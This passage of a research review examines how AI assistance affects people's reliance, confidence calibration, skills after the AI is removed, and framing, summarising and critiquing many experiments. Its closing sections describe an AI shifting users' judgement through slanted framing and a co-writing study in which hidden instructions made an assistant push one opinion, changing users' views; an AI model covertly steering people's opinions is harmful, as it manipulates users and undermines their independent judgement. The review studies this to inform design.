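People also have to decide whether to consult an AI at all, and experience may not improve that decision either. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied this in three experiments with 2,691 adults and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. One group had a chatbot available and used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Because the groups were different people, the gap shows that the average expectation was too low, but not whether any particular person underestimated their own use.

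In the second experiment, people expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task. It saved about 8 seconds, which could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older model. A better model might not have helped much, because people spent more than half of their time with the AI on writing the prompt.

The third experiment tested whether using AI corrects this mistake. The researchers assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy ones. People who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone would have been faster.

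This finding fits the compliance account better than the calibration account, but it concerns a habit of asking AI and doesn't show whether people accept wrong answers. The researchers measured the effect minutes later, so it may have been inertia that would have worn off by the next day. The finding does show how people can lack feedback even when nothing is hidden, since those who used AI could see how long the task took but not how long it would have taken without it.

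### Do people who trust AI think less?

Surveys can reach people who have used AI at work for months or years. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers who used it at least once a week. Workers more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich's measures included performance tests as well as self-reports, according to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025).

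Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. In their statistical model, students whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average used it 0.64 standard deviations more. Students whose use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand things.

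The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in this model, from trust to use and from use to thinking. The data would also fit a model in which students who dislike reflection turn to AI more often, then come to trust it because it gets their coursework done. A heavy workload could also produce this pattern, since it leaves students less time to reflect and more reason to use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causes, because each student answered only once. Lee and colleagues' and Gerlich's surveys have the same problem.

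The students also rated their own trust, use and thinking in a single questionnaire that took seven to ten minutes. Someone who thinks of herself as independent may report more reflection and less AI use than an observer would record. Yu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt such self-reports, since people expected to use AI much less than others actually did.

Even if trust causes people to think less critically, they may be checking less out of habit, which would be compliance, or because they have learned that the AI is reliable, which would be calibration. To tell which, a researcher would have to know how often the AI was right on the tasks where people had stopped checking.

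Choudhuri and colleagues came closer to testing whether experience teaches people when to think for themselves. If it does, the link between heavy use and low engagement should be weaker among students with more experience of AI than among those with less, but they found that it was not. Understanding the technology may matter more. Among the 115 students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less.

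## Does an AI's confidence change people's confidence in themselves?

To be calibrated, people have to know how reliable both they and the AI are. Working with an AI might teach them this, or it might leave them with a level of confidence that matches the AI's accuracy instead of their own. For example, a loan officer might be right 65% of the time and use software that is right 85% of the time and displays 85% confidence. If she begins to feel 85% sure of the judgements she makes alone, she has become overconfident by adopting a figure that is accurate only for the software.

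### Forty questions alone, forty with an AI, forty alone again

*As Confidence Aligns* describes an experiment in which 270 people in the United States used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. For each answer they stated how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. The researchers expected the session to take about 30 minutes.

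The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions (80%), closely matching its average confidence of 80.4%. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the AI could affect those ratings only through what it had shown them on earlier questions.

The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. This gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people started working with the AI. In the final stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start, so about 70% of the shift remained. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

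Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Their gap shrank by 0.32 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, compared with 0.53 for people without feedback. By the final stage, their gap was no longer clearly smaller than at the start, while people without feedback kept most of the reduction.

This experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, and the AI's average confidence was the same for everyone. Most people began less sure than the AI, so if they had simply grown more confident with practice, they would have moved closer to the AI's 80% average. The researchers reply that some people who began above the AI's level came down, and that accuracy did not improve with practice. But people who start unusually high tend to come down anyway. The timing is better evidence of the AI's influence, because the gap narrowed when the AI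 appeared. A stronger test would give different people AIs with different levels of confidence.

### Why copying can help or harm

Suppose a person's confidence moves a fraction k of the way towards the AI's. Her overconfidence, meaning her average confidence minus her accuracy, then becomes:

new overconfidence = (1 − k) × old overconfidence + k × (AI's confidence − her accuracy)

This formula doesn't include the AI's accuracy, so copying an AI helps her if its displayed confidence is close to how often she is right, even if it is far from how often the AI is right. The table applies the formula to loan officers who are right 65% of the time and move their confidence halfway towards the AI's.

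| Officer's starting confidence | After copying an AI that displays 85% | After copying an AI that displays 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (10 points too low) | 70% (5 too high) | 60% (5 too low) |
| 75% (10 too high) | 80% (15 too high) | 70% (5 too high) |
| 95% (30 too high) | 90% (25 too high) | 80% (15 too high) |

Five of these six officers end up better calibrated, and none of them has learned anything about lending or about herself.

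In *As Confidence Aligns*, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI during the stage with the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. Moving towards it generally helped the other 69, of whom 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. At the start, people who were more accurate were also slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link had almost disappeared by the final stage (0.03).

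Copied confidence also seems to have affected how people used the AI's advice. Among the 90 people whose AI acted as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more of its right answers, accepted fewer of its wrong ones and made less accurate final decisions. The researchers' explanation is that the AI's high confidence had made people surer of their own answers. If so, people who adopt an AI's confidence may accept fewer of its answers, and researchers who counted only accepted answers would conclude that these people had become less compliant. These findings are correlations, however, and the people with worse calibration may have differed from the others in other ways.

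Participants with an advising AI also stated their confidence in their final decision, after seeing its answer. On average this was 3.0 points from the AI's confidence, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. That closeness was probably justified, because their final decision matched the AI's answer 88% of the time and so should have been right nearly as often. Confidence of 80% was far too high for the decisions they made alone, though it suited those they made with the AI.

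### A cautious AI and a confident one

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* makes the missing comparison by varying the AI's confidence. In this November 2026 experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed "blasts", immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many of them. Participants first judged 100 images and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged images without the AI or any feedback, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score. The median session took 48 minutes.

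Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was 94% accurate, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgements. A second group saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the model's accuracy, so that more than 80% of them were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

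The table compares the first round with the final test. Calibration error is the reliability part of the Brier score, and lower is better. Resolution measures how well people's probabilities separated blasts from other cells.

| What people saw | Calibration error | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
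| Categories only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. It reduced calibration error by an estimated 0.020, with a plausible range of 0.011 to 0.030. On a simpler measure, expected calibration error, the average gap between people's stated probabilities and the truth fell from 21 percentage points to 16. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, with no sign that any display helped more than the others.

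People in all three groups started out too extreme, with almost half of their answers at most 10% or at least 90%. According to the researchers' model, when people in the cautious group said 90% in the first round, the cell was a blast only about 68% of the time. By the final test, that figure had risen to 76%. They were now less ready to say 90%, but had not become much better at recognising blasts.

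The well-calibrated display did not make people's answers more extreme, even though more than 80% of its probabilities were near-certain, compared with almost half of their own. If people copied whatever confidence they saw, their answers would have become more extreme. The researchers suggest that this display had no effect because people were already too extreme and it gave them no example of greater caution.

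### Did people learn which cells were difficult?

The calibration account requires that people in the cautious group learned which cells are hard to classify, as Carla could tell easy loan applications from hard ones. They might instead have expressed less confidence in every answer by the same rule.

Resolution is an imperfect test of this, as the example of judges A and B showed, so the researchers also used a standard called Blackwell informativeness.

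Suppose a participant thinks that some cells are obviously blasts and others are doubtful. She gives 95% confidence for the obvious ones and 75% for the doubtful ones, but is right 75% and 65% of the time. The test first replaces her stated confidence with how often she is right, so her judgements become 75% and 65%. If she later lowers her confidence to 80% and 68% for the same two sets of cells, she is still right 75% and 65% of the time, so her adjusted judgements stay the same. The test correctly shows that she has learned nothing about individual cells.

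Now suppose she learns to sort the cells better, so that she is right 85% of the time about those she finds obvious and 55% about the rest. If the two sets are equally large, her average is still 70%, but her judgements are more spread out. Blackwell proved in 1951 that calibrated judgements spread out in this way are at least as good for every decision as the less spread-out ones with the same average, however bad each kind of mistake is. Someone with the more spread-out judgements can always blur them to recreate the others, but can't do the reverse.

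People's judgements were only slightly more spread out in the final test than in the first round. The increase was no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for people who had seen only categories, which do not show which cells are difficult, so it probably came from practice. The AI's judgements were far more spread out than anyone's. The researchers conclude that people adopted a general level of caution but did not learn which cells required it.

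This conclusion is plausible but not certain. The researchers had not planned the Blackwell test in advance, and they compared the curves by eye. Resolution rose slightly more with the cautious display than with the others. The difference could be chance, but people may have learned a little about individual cells.

People can also become more cautious overall without imitating the AI. The researchers had told participants that the AI was about 94% accurate. A participant who sees it give a cell only a 70% chance of being a blast could reasonably infer that the task is harder than it looks, and that a novice should be less certain still. She would then have learned something true about her overall ability, but not about which of her answers to doubt. The Blackwell test can't separate this inference from copying, because both lower her confidence in every answer.

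An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts with a task on which people are underconfident. Someone who copies a cautious AI would become less sure and so worse calibrated, while someone who is learning how often she is right should become surer. Until such an experiment is done, compliance could still explain why people are better calibrated after using an AI. In the cell experiment, people who saw the cautious display may have accepted its confidence uncritically and become better calibrated only because they happened to get that display.

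The result also creates a difficulty for designers, because the display that most improves someone's immediate decisions may teach them the least. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier research in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI whose confidence had been exaggerated, because they trusted it more. The paper suggests that designers keep the model's accurate probabilities available and label any altered version as a teaching aid, rather than secretly understate the model's confidence.

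### Which feedback teaches people about themselves?

Feedback on an AI's answers can protect people from its overconfidence. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with an overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right at first, but only 19% in the last ten rounds. However, they were judging the AI's answers, not their own.

Learning about oneself seems harder. The novices in the cell experiment saw 100 true answers in the first round, yet two of the three groups were no better calibrated at the end. Earlier research also found that telling people the outcome after each judgement does not improve their calibration. One reason may be that no single outcome can show that 90% confidence was too high. A person who says 90% and is wrong may have met the one case in ten she expected to get wrong. She has to keep count over many answers to discover that she is wrong in one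 case in three.

In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested three ways to improve people's calibration on income predictions, with no AI involved. Showing people how their confidence compared with their accuracy improved calibration. Asking them to consider why they might be wrong also helped, but people found this more demanding and liked it less. Asking them to treat each answer as a bet did not clearly help.

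In a further experiment, people whose confidence Ma and colleagues had calibrated rejected an AI's correct advice less often and made better decisions, but they accepted its wrong advice as often as before. People who know how often they are wrong have a reason to listen to the AI, but this doesn't help them identify which of its answers to doubt. In the 2026 cell experiment, people's calibration improved without any feedback on their confidence, but only with an AI that happened to be cautious enough.

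### When the AI displays no number

Chatbots usually answer without stating a probability, so people have no figure to copy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports an experiment on this kind of advice, in which 300 people each planned four events, such as a camping trip or a dinner party. A randomly chosen half received advice from GPT-4 on the second and third events. Everyone planned the first and last events without it, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after planning each one.

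The researchers conclude that the advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but their evidence is weak. They found no overall difference in self-confidence between the two groups. They did find that among people who received advice, confidence after planning was less closely related to confidence before it, though this result only just reached statistical significance. The advice may have reassured people who were unsure of themselves, but it may also have made some confident people less confident.

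Before the final event, people who had received advice were no more or less confident in themselves than people who had not, so any effect of the advice had not lasted. *As Confidence Aligns* did find a lasting shift, but the studies differ in several ways. Colombatto and colleagues gave people two pieces of advice instead of 40, and the advice included no confidence figure. Changes in self-confidence may persist only if people see the AI's confidence many times. If so, daily use would affect self-confidence more than a short experiment suggests.

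An AI's explanation can also make people more confident than they should be. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, and their confidence had barely changed. Explanations then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's rating scale, but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined to give advice, and found no evidence that this changed how sure people were of their own first answers. One possible explanation is that people take an AI's abstention as information about the AI, but take repeated confidence percentages as an example of how sure they should be themselves.

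### Overestimating work done with an AI

People also have to judge how well they have done with the AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on every problem. The session took 42 minutes on average.

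Participants solved an average of 13.0 problems, about three more than people in an earlier study who took the same test without AI. But they estimated they had solved 16.5. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments with puzzles, the AI improved people's results but left them too confident.

Before starting, participants predicted that they would solve 16.0 problems with AI and 11.6 without it, and that the AI alone would solve 16.5. After the twenty problems, they raised their estimate of their own score with AI by only half a problem. The new estimate was further from their actual score and almost exactly what they had predicted for the AI alone. They may therefore have judged their work by their opinion of ChatGPT rather than by how the problems had gone.

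GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Someone who used a stronger model and still estimated 16 or 17 might be right, or might even have underestimated herself. Her calibration would have improved without her learning anything, because the AI had improved.

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a second experiment by the same researchers. They assigned 452 people to work with or without AI and offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score. Those with AI again did better and overestimated their results despite the bonus, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the error.

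People who worked alone also misjudged themselves, showing the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. The researchers' statistical model showed no such effect among people with AI, but in the first experiment's raw averages, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 problems and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because someone who solves 16 of 20 problems can't overestimate by more than four.

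In the chat logs, most participants pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, which helps explain why people with AI misjudged their results. Struggling with a problem gives people some evidence of how likely they are to be wrong, which they lose when AI solves it for them. Dolan reports that participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers to check.

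In Fernandes and colleagues' study, participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. This is weak evidence against the hope that familiarity with AI will correct overconfidence, because the study measured knowledge only once and did not follow participants as they gained experience.

Showing people how much of the work they are handing over may help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most of them practised with an AI that gave full solutions on request. Between problems, some of those with the AI saw a message about how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills. They requested fewer full solutions than people who did not see the message, and did better on the test.

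## How well do people judge once the AI is taken away?

People who work with an AI still need their own judgement, because the system may go down or give a doubtful answer. In a withdrawal test, researchers take the AI away and compare people's work with their own earlier unassisted work or, better, with the work of people who never had the AI. The difference is called the skilling effect.

Suppose a loan officer judged 80% of applications correctly before she had an AI, and judges 70% correctly on a day when it is down. She may have lost skill, or she may be making less effort. Her confidence may have changed, so that she gives up on applications she could have assessed, or trusts a first impression she would once have checked. Or she may just be unsettled by the contrast between working with a helpful tool and without it, which could wear off within a day.

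| Possible cause | How a researcher could recognise it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | She still does worse after a break, even with a bonus for right answers |
| Less effort | She spends less time or skips more cases, and a bonus closes the gap |
| Changed confidence | Her stated confidence fits her accuracy less well, or she gives up on cases she could get right |
| Losing a tool | The drop is largest straight after the AI goes, and people who lose some other useful tool show it too |

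### Twelve headlines in four weeks

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested 67 adults in three 40-minute sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot and judged them again, before judging four new items alone. The researchers designed the chatbot to argue for the right answer, and beforehand they dropped six items that it had misjudged.

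The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The researchers conclude that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities".

The answers people gave at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, are a better test of lasting damage, because a lasting loss of skill should already show in them. Accuracy on these answers was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that the larger fall came at least partly from fatigue, or from a dependence on the chatbot that developed during the session and then faded.

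Their results don't rule out a lasting loss either. The plausible range for the change at the start of the session is from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The difference between the 15.3-point and 6.8-point falls could also be due to chance. Each person judged only four items at each stage, so a single mistake lowered their score by 25 points.

The study had no group without the AI. People who never used the chatbot might also have done worse by the third session, because they were bored or the later items happened to be harder. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy after the chatbot sessions was on fabricated items. If participants had only become more willing to call items real, they would have got more of the real ones right. They didn't, so they had become worse at telling real from fake, whatever the cause.

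The study lasted a month, but participants spent only about two hours on it and discussed 12 items with the chatbot, so it provides little evidence about people who consult a chatbot every day.

### Getting it wrong or giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) included people who never had the AI. In three experiments with 1,222 adults, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to practise with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

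The table shows how people did on the last three problems. The final column divides the share of problems solved by the share attempted.

| Experiment | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI | Right when they tried: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| 2: fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

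The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test taken before the AI appeared, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17.

Skipped problems make up about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers make up the rest. Counting the two separately is more informative than a single accuracy score, but it doesn't cleanly separate effort from skill. Someone may skip a problem because they can't solve it, or type a careless answer because they have stopped trying. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could also be due to chance.

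Missed practice is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, since adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. People without the AI had just worked through about a dozen problems and had seen the right answer after each mistake, while many of those with the AI had copied the answers. The AI users may have failed to improve rather than got worse.

Small changes in effort could also produce gaps of this size. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, payment and feedback raised unaided accuracy from 42% to 64%. If Liu and colleagues had paid for right answers on the last three problems, they could have seen how much of the gap remained.

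Liu and colleagues tried to control for the effect of losing a tool. In their second experiment, participants without the AI had a sidebar with three worked solutions, which also disappeared before the final problems. But these participants had already seen the solutions, so they lost much less than those who had been using GPT-5. The researchers suggest that once an AI has answered in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before. They tested people straight after removing the AI, so they can't say whether the effect would last until the next day.

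Confidence may matter too. Liu and colleagues argue that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. This could explain why people skipped problems, but laziness would explain it equally well.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They then solved 65% of the final problems alone. Another 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and they solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% among people who never had the AI.

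Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89% of the problems. They had no more help than the comparison group but scored 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more diligent from the start, though an easy three-problem test beforehand had shown no clear difference. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

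Experiments that assign the kind of help at random provide better evidence. Riva and colleagues describe one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4, an older model. Students with unrestricted access scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on exams once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the lower exam grades.

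Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor rather than a source of finished answers. In four of the six, the steered learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the others, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Maier and colleagues' experiment with messages about how much help people were using had a result in the same direction as those four.

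The news study gives weaker support. On fabricated items, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be less accurate (−0.31). But Rani and colleagues examined 21 features of the conversations, so a few such correlations could arise by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

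People who get a hint still have to work out the last step themselves, so they get some evidence of which problems they tend to get wrong.

### Skills that people never acquire

Getting answers from an AI does the most harm to people who have not yet learned the task. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, software developers completed a task that required an unfamiliar programming library. According to Riva and colleagues, the trial had 52 participants and the task took 35 minutes. Developers who had used an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, compared with about 67% for those who had not used one.

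These developers had never used the library before, so they had not lost a skill. Their work with the assistant might still have looked competent, which Ke and colleagues (2026) call "false proficiency" in an article on medical training. A manager who sees only assisted work can't tell such a beginner from one who understands the task, and the beginner may not realize how little she understands. The beginner would also struggle to catch the AI's mistakes, however carefully she checked.

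### Experienced doctors without their AI

Evidence that established professionals lose skill comes mainly from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied specialists in Poland who used a non-generative AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on live video. Scientific American reports that each specialist had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and that the system was available only on some days.

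The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. If the examinations are independent, the plausible range for this six-point fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

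But Riva and colleagues caution that the design doesn't establish that using AI caused the doctors to lose skill. The study did not compare them with doctors who never received the system, so the fall could reflect anything else that changed between the two periods. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients who came later or on days without the AI may have been healthier. Nobody knew how many adenomas there were to find, so the data can't show whether the doctors missed more or the patients had fewer.

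Even if AI use did cause the fall, the detection rate doesn't show how. A doctor who has grown used to a system that marks suspicious spots may search the screen less actively when nothing marks them. That would be a change in attention, and she might recover quickly if she stopped using the system altogether. Or she may have become worse at recognising adenomas even when she looks directly at them. Recording where doctors look, or asking them to classify still images, could help distinguish these possibilities.

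### Lawyers who kept an advantage

A randomised trial of similar length found an improvement. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. According to the trial's registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lawyers in the AI group would receive training and then use a specialised drafting tool in both their daily work and the test tasks.

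Lawyers wrote better drafts with the AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports gains of 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, as scored by attorneys who didn't know who had used AI. Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, reports that the junior lawyers' drafts improved most.

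After 90 days, all the lawyers also redlined (reviewed and corrected) other drafts without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, which would put the average senior AI user ahead of about two-thirds of the senior non-users. Juniors who had used AI showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores were more spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones. A firm that judged its lawyers by their AI-assisted drafts would have concluded that the juniors were learning the most.

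Redlining tests judgement more directly than most tasks in this field, because a lawyer has to find what is wrong with a plausible document. Rejecting an AI's bad suggestions takes the same ability. The seniors may have developed it by correcting the AI's drafts for three months. In that case, the test happened to measure the skill they had practised with the AI, and they might have done less well at writing a patent from scratch.

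The result for juniors is much less certain. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 juniors took the unassisted test, and that just seven of them had worked without AI. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is therefore around ±0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain or loss as large as the seniors' gain. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete all the tasks, which may have made the remaining groups less comparable. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there.

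In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warns young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence". This is a claim about confidence, so researchers can't confirm it with redlining scores. They would have to ask the juniors how well they thought they had done.

Inexperienced people sometimes keep what they gain from using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they later did a task without AI.

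Customer-support agents also kept part of their gain from AI when it was unavailable. According to Riva and colleagues, an AI assistant helped 5,172 agents at one company resolve 15% more issues per hour over a period of months. During outages, the agents lost the assistant without warning, like the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but they still worked faster than they had before they got it. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so the others may have picked up good replies from it. But issues resolved per hour is a poor measure of judgement, because an agent can close a case quickly with bad advice.

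### Law students who understood more

Before running an experiment, researchers at the University of Minnesota registered their prediction that AI would weaken students' understanding of the law. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, describes the experiment in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Law students had to work out the rules in a set of legal materials, half of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half without AI. Then all the students answered questions about the materials and applied the rules to a new case, without AI.

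The students who had used AI did better on the new case. They had also written better summaries of the rules, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of those summaries. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped them understand the law. The researchers had told them to check the AI's summary against the sources and to ask about anything unclear, so these students had more guidance than most chatbot users.

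At the end of the session, every student had about 20 minutes to revise their work with AI. Those whose unaided work had been good made it worse. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired and accepted changes that made their writing less precise. If so, students who reasoned well alone accepted bad advice soon afterwards, so testing people without AI tells us little about what they do when they have it. The experiment took three hours, and Schwarcz says it can't show the long-term effects of using AI.

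### A test one week later

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment is the best suited to distinguishing the four causes of a drop, although they didn't find a drop. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. All the students took a short test without AI immediately afterwards, and another a week later.

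Because the second test came a week later, it can't reflect the immediate shock of losing a tool. Both groups earned lottery tickets for right answers, so both had a reason to try. Participants also rated their own knowledge, which shows whether AI had made them overconfident.

On the immediate test, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some of this gain may reflect cheating, because they also broke the test's rules more often. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which could be due to chance. The students who could use AI did not rate their knowledge higher than the others did, so AI had not inflated their confidence.

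Fourteen other experiments on AI and learning show a similar gain, averaging 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. But many of these experiments tested tutors that researchers had designed or restricted for teaching, not the chatbots people ordinarily use.

Contractor and Reyes's results differ from Liu and colleagues' partly because people used the AI differently. Most people in the fractions experiment got answers from the AI to the kind of problem they would be tested on. Contractor and Reyes's students most often asked ChatGPT to explain things. The few who used it only to write for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but did no better when they wrote alone a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of these students, so this is weak evidence, though it fits the experiments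 on answers and hints.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their score on the later test, or would have changed it. Those who had been allowed to use AI estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had studied without it expected a gain of 25.5 points. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so general familiarity was not enough for them to judge how much it would help. Students apparently learned this by doing the particular task with AI, as the calibration account would predict. But using AI did not make them better at judging their own knowledge, since both groups guessed that they had got about 37% of the answers right, when the average was 51%.

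## Do people take over an AI's framing and biases?

An AI can change someone's judgement without telling them anything false, through the options it lists, the considerations it puts first, the name it gives the problem, and the first draft it often writes.

Suppose a bakery wants to borrow money for a second oven, and an AI summarises the application for a loan officer. The AI could head its summary "growth opportunity" and report that sales rose 18% last year, the owner repaid two earlier loans on time, and a supermarket has asked for the bakery's bread. Or it could head the summary "concentration risk" and report that one café buys 40% of the bread, the lease ends in 14 months, and flour prices have risen by a fifth. All six statements are true, but an officer who reads the first summary will probably approve the loan, while one who reads the second will probably hesitate. Neither officer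 has accepted a wrong answer, so a test of whether people follow wrong advice would not detect the AI's influence.

A first draft can have the same effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) uses the term *reactive writing* for a shift in how people write with AI, from finding ideas in memory to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. An officer who edits an AI's draft report may correct every sentence she disagrees with and still never think about the lease.

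### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people take over an AI's bias, using GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept with the tab key. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

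*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) found that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's slant. Those who used the assistant were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey after the task.

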